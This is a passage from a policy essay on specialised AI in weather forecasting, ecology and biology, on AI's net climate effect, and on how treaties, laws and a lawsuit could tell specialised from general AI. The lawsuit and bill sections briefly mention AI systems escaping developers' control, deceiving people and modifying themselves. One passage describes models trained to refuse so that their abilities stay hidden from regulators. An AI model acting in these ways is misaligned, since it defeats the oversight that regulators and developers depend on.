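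NeuralGCM's physics seems to help it handle moderate warming. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, the model responded plausibly when researchers warmed the sea surface by 1 or 2°C, but diverged from physical expectations at 4°C. The version in the 2025 benchmark also doesn't include greenhouse gases, and users have to supply the sea temperatures. It can therefore help show how the atmosphere would respond to a warmer ocean, but not how much a given amount of carbon dioxide would warm the ocean.

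Some learned components of climate models can extrapolate to climates warmer than those they were trained on. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) describes work by Han and colleagues, who trained a neural network only on simulations with present-day seas and put it inside a physics-based climate model. The combined model ran stably for a decade with seas 4°C warmer and reproduced the changes in extreme rain. Scientists will still need physics-based models to find out which designs can extrapolate.

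NeuralGCM is already useful for shorter periods. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry used it with AIFS to predict when the monsoon would arrive, and sent the forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers, who could use them to decide when to plant.

### Identifying species and mapping habitats

Ecologists usually have a simpler problem than forecasters, because they mostly need to find out what is in nature now rather than predict its future state. Cheap cameras and microphones record far more than ecologists can look at or listen to.

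Camera traps take a picture when something moves in front of them. Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 3.2 million pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania, in which volunteers had identified 48 species. The network could classify 99.3% of the pictures as accurately as the volunteers (96.6%) and leave those it was unsure about to people. They estimated that this would save more than eight years of full-time work.

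Networks that identify animals in camera-trap pictures can be much less accurate in a new place. Beery and colleagues (2018) tested one on pictures from the American Southwest. It misidentified about 19% of pictures from locations it had trained on and 41% from new ones, partly because it had learned to rely on the background. More varied training data should help. Google trained SpeciesNet, released in 2025, on more than 65 million pictures from many countries.

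For sound, the best-known system is BirdNET, from Cornell University and Chemnitz University of Technology. It turns each three-second clip into a *spectrogram*, a picture of how pitch and loudness change, and then recognises the species much as an image classifier would. Kahl and colleagues (2021) described a version that covered 984 species, and later versions cover more than 6,000. On recordings of a single bird, the 2021 version had an average precision of 0.791 out of 1. It did much worse outdoors, where birds sing over each other and the wind.

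Google's Perch identifies animals by their sounds. Its second version, from 2025, covers nearly 15,000 species, including frogs, insects and mammals, yet has only about 12 million parameters. An ecologist can adapt it to a new sound with a few examples. Researchers in Hawaii used Perch to look for honeycreepers, a group of endangered birds, and Google DeepMind says they found the birds' calls nearly 50 times faster than with their usual methods.

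Satellite images can show where species might live. Lang and colleagues (2023) used them to estimate tree height worldwide at a resolution of 10 metres. They trained a neural network on height measurements from a laser instrument on the International Space Station, which are accurate but cover only scattered points. They found that trees taller than 30 metres cover 5% of the world's land, and that only about a third of those forests are in protected areas.

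Gillespie and colleagues (2024) mapped individual species rather than habitats. Their model, Deepbiosphere, combines aerial images of California with half a million sightings by members of the public to map more than 2,000 plant species. On a standard measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.88 for common alternatives. It could also detect how plant communities changed after a severe wildfire.

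NatureLM-audio, from the nonprofit Earth Species Project, connects a sound-recognition network to Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model from Meta. The language model lets users play a recording and ask various questions about it in plain words, such as which species is calling or whether the animal is young or adult. Robinson and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 200 species left out of its training. It named the right one about 20% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Training on human speech and music seemed to help it with animal sounds.

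This is impressive, but 20% is too low for a wildlife survey. Perch, which is several hundred times smaller, would probably be better for counting familiar birds. NatureLM-audio is more promising for unfamiliar animals and for questions that nobody has built a classifier to answer. Its Llama model has 8 billion parameters and was far from the frontier even when Meta released it.

### Does AI help the climate?

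Technology companies often say that AI will cut more emissions than it causes. The International Energy Agency gave this some support in *Energy and AI* (2025). It estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications, for example to run factories and power grids more efficiently, could save about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, while data centres would emit 0.3 to 0.5 billion tonnes. Stern and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic, estimating savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes from power, food and road transport, against 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions from AI.

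Both estimates of savings describe what could happen if people adopted AI widely and used it well. The IEA warned that nothing currently ensures this. The estimates also compare the benefits of one set of systems with the harms of another. David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded the nonprofit Climate Change AI, thinks climate-friendly AI usually has little in common with power-hungry systems such as ChatGPT, and writes that "we can have the former without the latter."

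Rolnick's remark appears in *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026). Joshi examined prominent claims that AI benefits the climate and found that most were about what he calls traditional AI. According to Climate Action Against Disinformation, one of the campaign groups that commissioned the report, 26% of the 154 claims cited published academic research and 36% cited no evidence. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

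Google has claimed that AI could reduce global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. Joshi traced this claim to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. According to National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*, companies have defended their methods. Joshi's study surveys claims by companies and institutions, so it can show that their evidence is weak but not that the savings don't exist.

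His figures on energy are more useful for separating the two kinds of AI. In scenarios for 2030 by the engineering company Schneider Electric, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI. The IEA attributes roughly 15% of data centres' electricity use to AI, with great uncertainty. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so AI's share was only around 0.2%, but it is growing quickly.

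WeatherNext and the AIFS ensemble are generative in the technical sense, since they produce many possible versions of next week's weather, but they need far less energy than the physics-based forecasts they compete with. The heavy energy use comes from general-purpose models with hundreds of millions of users, so "generative" isn't quite the right dividing line between energy-intensive AI and the rest.

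Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) published the broadest estimate of AI's net effect on climate change in August 2026. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, they added AI to DICE, a well-known economic model of climate change. The resulting model, DICE-AI, includes the emissions from computing, the emissions avoided through AI's applications and the extra emissions of a larger economy. They considered a modest future, in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and a transformative one, in which its effect resembles that of the Industrial Revolution. In both, governments do little more about emissions than they do now.

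| Billion tonnes of CO₂ a year in 2100 | Modest AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| DICE without the added effects of AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Larger economy | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Savings from applications (by subtraction) | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

In the modest future, the savings nearly cancel out the emissions from computing. Most of the net increase comes from people being richer and consuming more, as it would with almost any technology that raised incomes. In the transformative future, computing is the larger problem. For AI not to increase emissions overall, its applications would have to make the whole economy about 28% less carbon-intensive in the modest case and 90% in the transformative one.

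These projections run to 2100, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence. The starting figure for computing emissions also looks high. Ye and colleagues begin with 220 million tonnes a year for the AI sector, based on estimates for data centres around 2020 and including the emissions from building them. Alex de Vries-Gao, whose work Joshi cites, puts AI's total for 2025 at 33 to 80 million tonnes.

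DICE-AI also treats AI as a single product, so the savings grow only when the whole AI sector grows. It can't show what would happen if a country expanded specialised AI for power grids without expanding general AI. If Rolnick is right, the country could keep much of the saving and avoid most of the emissions from computing. But some savings might depend on general-purpose models, such as those from helping thousands of small firms that can't afford a specialised system. Nobody has measured how many of the savings do.

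A carbon price would deal with emissions from either kind of AI. In the low-abatement scenarios, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest future and a quarter in the transformative one. With the model's best carbon tax, they cancel about 4% in the modest future and 1% in the transformative one. Climate concerns are therefore a good reason to price carbon and to doubt companies' claims, but a weaker reason to restrict general AI.

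### Public data and measurement

Forecasting depends very little on frontier models. If companies stopped developing them, AIFS would still produce forecasts, and researchers could keep improving it with ECMWF's open-source tools. Google has also released WeatherNext 2 to researchers. Its Gemini chatbot now gives weather forecasts, but they come from the specialised model, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

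More capable general models might help scientists design better weather models. But weather is chaotic, which makes it a good example of Amodei's point that extra intelligence can improve some predictions only slightly. Better measurements of today's atmosphere are a more certain way to improve next week's forecast.

Forecasters rely heavily on data that public bodies collect. WeatherNext 3's training data included ERA5, NASA's rainfall estimates, and measurements from ships, buoys and about 5,000 airport weather stations. It also included data from some 15,000 other stations, mostly in Europe and North America. In places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, the model's early predictions were strongly biased. The developers reduced these biases by adding artificial stations with values from ECMWF's physics-based data, which is a reasonable fix but does not replace measurements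 from real stations.

AI weather models still depend on physics-based ones. When ECMWF prepared a new version of its physics-based system in 2026, it found that the old version of its AI model, AIFS, performed worse with the new system's data, so it had to replace both on the same day. A government that closed its physics-based system to save money would also remove the data that many AI forecasts start from.

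Ecology's main shortage is of correctly labelled examples. BirdNET and Perch cover many species largely because volunteers recorded birds and named them, and Deepbiosphere needed half a million plant sightings. Examples are scarcest for rare species and in poor countries. A language model may help a little, as NatureLM-audio did with species absent from its training data, but people still have to record those species in the field.

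## Can a law tell specialised AI from general AI?

A government that wanted to stop the race but keep AlphaFold would need a rule that officials could apply to a particular model, preferably before anyone trained it. Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed several. Most would leave nearly all of today's specialised systems alone, mainly because those systems are small. The difficult cases are a few very large biological models and the hybrids. Any fixed limit would also get worse at separating specialised from general AI over time.

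### Four things a law could measure

Training compute is the easiest to measure. A developer knows roughly how much a run will need before starting it, and an inspector can compare the claim with the number of chips and how long they ran. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit models by what they can do. But they think nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead.

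A limit on training compute applies regardless of what a model is for. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Evo 2, which was trained only on DNA, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴. A limit that stopped DeepSeek-V3 but allowed Evo 2 would have to fall in the narrow gap between those figures. Training compute limits also miss small models that are unusually capable for their size, and don't account for what a model gains from computing for longer when someone uses it.

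Breadth of tasks is closer to what worries people about general AI, but officials would have to decide what counts as one task, which is already disputed for AlphaFold 3. A breadth test could also miss a narrow system that matters a great deal to the race. A model that only designed and ran machine-learning experiments would be specialised by most definitions but could still help build the next frontier model.

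A law could classify an AI system by its intended use, meaning what the developer built it to do. The European Union's AI Act already does this for many products, relying on the "intended purpose" that a provider gives in its instructions and advertising. This approach doesn't always favour specialised AI. Software that reads breast scans is usually "high-risk" under the Act, because medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. A far more capable chatbot isn't high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses the Act covers. Providers can also easily misstate a system's intended use.

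The last candidate is a test for autonomy, which would cover self-driving cars and laboratory robots that run chemistry experiments. It would miss a capable model that only answers questions, until somebody wrote software that let it act. Since that software usually comes after training, a regulator who tested the model alone would underestimate what customers could do with it.

Lawmakers can reduce these mistakes by combining tests. A rule that covers only models that are both large and broad exempts Evo 2, which is large but trained only on DNA, and a small chatbot, which is broad but weak. However, the combined rule misses more of the models it should cover than either test would alone, because it exempts any model that is either small or narrow.

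### A treaty with a very low limit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, from November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It sorts training runs by size:

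- **Up to 10²² FLOP:** anyone may train a model without asking.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** the treaty bans the run.

Developers could also continue training models that existed before the treaty, but with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

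The treaty's exemption for specialised AI, in Article VIII, covers research, such as inventing better algorithms or chips, but not training. Under that article, application-specific research is "permitted and encouraged" if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities, and the examples include drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Article IV limits training, and the treaty's definition of a training run includes any process that adjusts an AI's parameters, whatever the purpose. A climate scientist could therefore study a new model design freely and still need two governments' approval to train a large version of it.

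Specialised training above 10²⁴ FLOP requires special permission. Article IV lets the coalition's technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carve-out can allow supervised training above that limit, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China could each veto any carve-out. The treaty treats anyone who breaks the limits without a carve-out as trying to build superintelligence.

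So a company with a promising cancer model would depend on the goodwill of both Washington and Beijing. That could be hard to get from two rivals, particularly if the company's success would help one more than the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up some beneficial AI, but they accept this because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable, and a treaty that wrongly stops a protein model does much less harm than one that wrongly allows a superintelligence.

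The treaty would restrict smaller projects less, but it would still affect them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A university group could train a model the size of AlphaFold 2 in its own building. A hospital network training a larger model on patients' records would have to show the records to inspectors, who could examine them under supervision but not take them away.

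Restrictions on research may be harder to enforce than limits on the size of training runs. Evo 2's developers used a new network design, StripedHyena 2, which they found processed very long DNA sequences faster than a transformer. Long sequences matter for language models too, so officials would have to decide whether this design, though invented for DNA, falls under Article VIII, which restricts improvements that would greatly reduce the compute needed for advanced general-purpose systems. Until they put it on the approved list, nobody could use it in a run above 10²² FLOP.

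The draft also allows auditors to work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Such organisations could easily include large biology laboratories. The treaty also restricts everyone's research into more efficient AI chips, so specialised developers would no longer benefit from the steady fall in computing costs they have relied on.

### Europe's definition of a general-purpose model

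Of the laws in force, the EU's AI Act goes furthest in defining generality. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That wording leaves much open to dispute, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a quick check. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

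A model can meet both conditions and still fall outside the definition if it is narrow. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and generates text, but only transcribes speech. Models that only play games or simulate the weather are also outside the definition.

ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, and Evo 2 both exceed 10²³ FLOP, but they generate proteins and DNA, not language or pictures, so they probably fall outside as well. The Commission can still include a model that fails the quick check if it is exceptionally general. Someone could argue that a model covering all of biology qualifies, but the argument would be weak.

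This suggests that a law can separate most specialised systems from general ones fairly easily. But the EU has an easier task than MIRI, because much less depends on how a model is classified. A company whose model counts as general-purpose has to document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which adds duties on safety testing, security and incident reporting. Companies can tolerate these duties. If the same definition decided who was allowed to train a model at all, they would spend far more on lawyers to keep their models outside it.

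The Act also exempts AI that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. This helps a university with a protein model, since the exemption has no compute limit. A company that sold access to the same model couldn't rely on the exemption.

However, the exemption doesn't say which sciences it means, so it could cover research on AI itself. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A frontier company that kept its best model for its own researchers, and never meant to sell it, could argue that the Act didn't apply. Amodei worries most about AI being used this way, to help build better AI. A government that copied the exemption into a stricter law would need to state that the exemption doesn't cover AI research.

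### American limits, and Aguirre's

The United States briefly had a stricter rule for biological models than for other AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it didn't ban any models. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because officials feared that such models could help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

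At the time, few models had used enough compute to exceed the biological limit. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that one Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had used about six times the limit. ESM3 and Evo 2 have since exceeded it too.

The word "primarily" would eventually have caused trouble. A model trained on 60% DNA would have been subject to the lower limit, while one trained on 40% DNA and 60% ordinary text would have been subject to the higher one, even though it might have been just as good at biology and better at everything else. An exemption for medical models would tempt developers to do the opposite and add enough medical data to a general model for it to qualify.

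Later American rules mostly use the 10²⁶ figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US bills often set a high training threshold. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 also has a breadth test, which requires a covered model to have been trained on broad data and to be adaptable to many tasks.

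U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the Department of Energy to run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The bill uses the same training-compute threshold, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* points out that publishing an open model would count as deploying it. Evo 2's training compute was about 1/45 of the threshold, so neither measure would cover it.

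Aguirre proposes a still higher cap, which would prohibit models that take more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train or that run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. His training limit is a thousand times MIRI's, even though both want to prevent superintelligence. A cap that high does almost nothing to separate specialised systems from general ones. Aguirre relies on licensing tiers and liability rules for that. These would burden biologists less, but officials would have to make many more judgements, which they could get wrong.

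### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems.

The definition of superintelligence changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the start of the month, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best general models might already meet that definition, depending on who chose the tasks. The bill itself set a higher threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence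 ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Neither version would cover AlphaFold, because it far exceeds people at only one task, predicting protein structures. The bill's breadth test therefore works well for the permanent ban.

The pause uses a compute threshold instead. Stan says it would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, which is well above the training compute of any specialised model with a public estimate. The sponsors' summary lists no exemption for specialised systems, but such systems would hardly need one at that threshold. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs".

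The limit would allow some capable general models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that gpt-oss-120B, a language model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. A company could keep building models of that size during the pause.

A less prominent part of the bill could cause more trouble for specialised AI. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Two of these, modifying their own functions and deceiving people, suggest a powerful general agent. Another is the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which a protein-design tool might have without being close to superintelligence. If officials applied the clause to AI of any size, they could ban a small biological model that the compute limit would have allowed.

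Congress could fix this by applying the clause only to advanced systems and dealing with dangerous biological tools in a separate law. This would be worth doing because the penalties are severe. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A small biotech company would probably avoid work that the clause might cover, even if a court would eventually have ruled in its favour.

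According to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, the bill was unlikely to pass in the Congress of the time, though several employees of AI companies supported it.

### The lawsuit against frontier developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of frontier AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people ask a court to stop unlawful business practices.

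Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement of AI systems
2. developing AGI or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

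Most of this doesn't apply to specialised AI. A weather model, for example, doesn't improve itself or break into computers. The order the plaintiffs want would stop further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so Google could presumably keep working on AlphaFold and WeatherNext even if it lost the case.

The third practice is less clear. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes frontier systems as "those at the leading edge of AI capability", without mentioning generality, and names bioweapons among the catastrophic risks. A leading protein-design model from one of these companies could arguably fit both descriptions. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), a plaintiff's own announcement, refers to advanced AI systems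 that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks", which also leaves open whether specialised models are included.

A judge who granted an order would have to make it specific enough for the companies to follow, and could exempt specialised systems in one sentence. Hybrids such as Google's AI co-scientist would be harder to deal with, because if Google could no longer improve Gemini, the next version of the co-scientist would have to run on the current Gemini. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the case as of 13 November.

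One of the plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill in September. Its chief executive told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Seven weeks later the group asked a court for a measure at least as drastic, but only against a handful of named companies. A list of defendants separates frontier developers from university biologists quite reliably, but it doesn't cover the next company to reach the frontier.

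### Where six systems would fall

To compare these rules, it helps to apply them to real models. EvolutionaryScale published its own figure for ESM3. For Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimates for AlphaFold and GraphCast are based instead on the hardware used and the training time. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, for instance, on 32 of Google's chips for about four weeks. At 30 to 50% of the chips' peak speed, that comes to between 0.6 and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4 represents the frontier because it has the largest public estimate of training compute.

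| System | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI draft | 2023 US order (revoked) | EU AI Act | Sanders and Casar pause | Aguirre's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | No report | Not general-purpose | Not covered | Below |
| GraphCast | About 10²² | On the line for approval | No report | Not general-purpose | Not covered | Below |
| AlphaFold 3 | 4–7 × 10²² | Needs approval | No report | Probably not general-purpose | Not covered | Below |
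| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned without a carve-out | Report | Probably not general-purpose | Not covered | Below |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned without a carve-out | Report | Probably not general-purpose | Not covered | Below |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned | Report | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | Covered | Below |

MIRI's limit would have forbidden both large biological models, although ESM3 exceeds it by only 7%. ESM3's developers could have trained a slightly smaller version and lost little, while Evo 2 would have had to shrink by more than half. No other rule here would have stopped either model, although the 2023 order would have required their developers to report them.

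The Sanders and Casar limit of 10²⁵ FLOP separates the two groups most cleanly, since it covers Grok 4 and none of the specialised systems. Anyone choosing a limit today only to spare biology and weather models would probably choose one close to it. Aguirre's cap is too high to cover Grok 4, but the largest models of 2026 would slightly exceed it if the guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is right.

### How a compute limit wears out

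A limit that works in 2026 won't work for long unless somebody keeps changing it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, as researchers find better algorithms. If a law forbids training above L, the number of years until developers can legally match a model that took C to train is:

log(C / L) / log 3

Training a model as capable as Grok 4 would become possible after about 3.6 years under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and after about 5.7 years under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A pause that relied only on a compute limit would let general AI catch up with today's frontier around 2030 and then pass it.

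The threefold figure is an average of past progress in language models, and a single invention can do much more. The transformer reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Limits on training would also push companies to look for more efficient algorithms, since these would be the main legal way to improve a model.

Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up. MIRI's draft provides for this, and in an emergency its director-general could lower the limit immediately for 30 days. But a falling limit would catch more specialised systems each year. If it started at 10²⁴ and fell threefold a year, it would drop below xTrimoPGLM's training compute in the first year. After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10²², just above GraphCast's, and after five it would be close to AlphaFold 2's. Biologists and forecasters would find better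 algorithms too, so their models might need less compute. So far, though, they have mostly used such savings to train larger models.

The training compute of specialised models is also growing towards the higher limits. At the 3.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for protein language models, a model starting from Evo 2's training compute would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year and 10²⁶ in about three. So a law that used only compute would miss capable general models below the limit and cover specialised ones above it.

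MIRI's answer is Article VIII, which is meant to stop the algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues say they would normally consider restricting research a bad idea. But they fear that otherwise ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and no acceptable government could monitor those computers. If they are right about the risk, their reasoning is hard to fault. But it means a lasting compute limit requires officials to classify ideas as well as models, and StripedHyena 2 shows how awkward that could be.

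The more modest fix is to add a breadth test, as the EU and California do, and let specialised models grow. Officials could then lower the limit for general models without affecting a DNA model, however large it became. This would protect specialised AI better than any single limit for all models. But much more would depend on how the law defined breadth, so companies would have a stronger reason to make general models look narrow.

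### Fine-tuning and relabelling

The simplest way to disguise a general model as a specialised one is to train it a little further on medical data and call it a medical system. This takes little compute, about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP to train a model with 27 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens. MIRI's draft treaty would allow this training, with approval, for models that existed before the treaty.

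Under the Commission's approach, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For gpt-oss-120B, that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than a typical medical start-up would use. The original developer keeps its own duties even if the new version is called medical.

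A developer could go further and train a large model from scratch on a mixture of medical and general data. A regulator's best response might be to test the finished model on work unrelated to medicine. If a supposed drug-discovery system can also write good software and plan a marketing campaign, it is a general model, even if it is sold as a medical one. The developer could train it to refuse such requests, but that would hide these abilities without removing them, so regulators would need to test a version that doesn't refuse. Companies can provide one if the law requires them to.

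Testing comes after training, so by the time a model fails a test, a company has already built what the law was supposed to prevent. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking for the training data in advance, as MIRI proposes. An inspector could see from the data, before training began, that a model trained only on DNA won't learn to write software, while one trained on most of the internet plus some medical journals very likely will.

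### Hybrids that fit neither class

Honest hybrids are harder to classify than disguised ones because their developers really do want to help patients. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has only one use, diagnosis, but gets most of its ability from a general model. In the Virtual Lab, a general model chose which specialised tools to use and in what order. A law can't sensibly put either whole system in the specialised or the general category.

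A law can regulate the parts of a system separately. Under every rule discussed here, the specialised tools in the Virtual Lab could keep improving as long as they stayed within the relevant compute limit, while the general model would be subject to the rules for general models. MIRI's draft and the Sanders and Casar pause both restrict new training but allow for the use of existing models, so hospitals could keep their current diagnostic assistants. Regulating the parts separately is reasonably clear and avoids having to decide whether an assistant is "really" medical.

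Controlling only the training of AI works only if existing models are safe to keep using. Scher and colleagues assumed this about the AI of August 2025, when running a model didn't obviously seem to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Amodei thinks AI has drastically sped up AI research since the summer of 2026.

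If he is right, the same general model could be designing antibodies in one data centre and its own successor in another. Compute and breadth would not distinguish these uses, so the law would have to rely on intended use, the easiest of the four tests to cheat. But the law might need to identify only one forbidden use, as Amodei's proposed waiting period does, and embedded evaluators could check for it inside the few frontier companies. Checking would be much harder with models that anyone can download, because their users could do AI research on their own machines without telling anyone.

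## Does specialised AI stay clear of the race and its dangers?

Even if officials could identify every specialised system correctly, exempting those systems might still be a mistake. The exemption would weaken a slowdown if specialised work greatly helped companies build more capable general models, and it would be risky if the exempt systems were themselves dangerous. Most specialised work seems to contribute little to the race, with a few exceptions that a law could name. The danger from the systems themselves is harder to dismiss, because a small model that handles only molecules can still help someone do harm.

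### Chips, methods, staff and money

Specialised and general AI run on the same chips, often in the same data centres, so every purchase helps to pay for the next generation of hardware. But specialised developers need very few chips. Even Evo 2 took less than half a per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4. And while chips are scarce, frontier companies can't use the ones that biologists are using.

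Scientific computing has helped general AI in the past, though. According to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, the US Department of Energy launched the computing revolution behind modern AI when it worked with Nvidia to run scientific calculations on graphics chips. The department wanted better science, but frontier developers later built their models on the same kind of hardware.

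Methods have mostly travelled from general AI to specialised AI. Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 to translate between languages, and biologists later adopted it for proteins. This borrowing doesn't speed up the race, but specialised systems can do so when they improve the inputs to AI development. Google's AlphaChip, for example, places components on computer chips, and Google has used it for several generations of the processors that train its Gemini models. Other researchers dispute how much better it is than conventional design software. AlphaChip is as narrow as AlphaFold, so an exemption for all narrow systems would protect some work that directly speeds up the race. The exemption should therefore exclude AI research and chip design for AI.

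Staff move both ways between general and specialised AI. Researchers from Meta's protein team founded EvolutionaryScale, and Liam Fedus, who helped to create ChatGPT at OpenAI, left to co-found Periodic Labs, which aims to automate materials research. But frontier companies can offer young scientists far more than a university can. Nobody seems to have counted the moves in each direction, so it is unclear whether a public programme that trains scientists in AI adds more people to the race than it removes.

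Money is the easiest link to measure. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AlphaFold's successors to design drugs, belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind. In January 2024, the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $82.5 million upfront, and potentially almost $3 billion more if the work succeeded. The upfront payments equalled roughly 0.02% of Alphabet's revenue that year, which was about $350 billion.

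Selling general models to drug companies funds frontier developers more directly. Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, and its customers include Sanofi and Novo Nordisk. Each subscription also gives the developer a reason to make its next model better at biology. Frontier companies don't publish how much they earn from drug companies, and they probably earn much more from software developers. Still, an exemption for medical uses of general models would let this income continue, whereas an exemption for training specialised models would bring frontier developers very little money.

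### The Genesis Mission

Governments also pay for AI in science, and the largest programme mixes specialised work with the race. President Trump launched the *Genesis Mission* in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and hopes to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), begins by describing "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has also presented it as a competition with China.

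The order didn't set a budget, Scientific American noted. By the spring of 2026, the department had awarded $320 million to build a shared platform of data, models and computers, and had offered a little over $290 million for research projects. IFP found that most of this came from money the department already had. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) added commitments from more than 15 agencies. The $5 billion includes research awards and funding opportunities, but the announcement doesn't separate new money from existing budgets.

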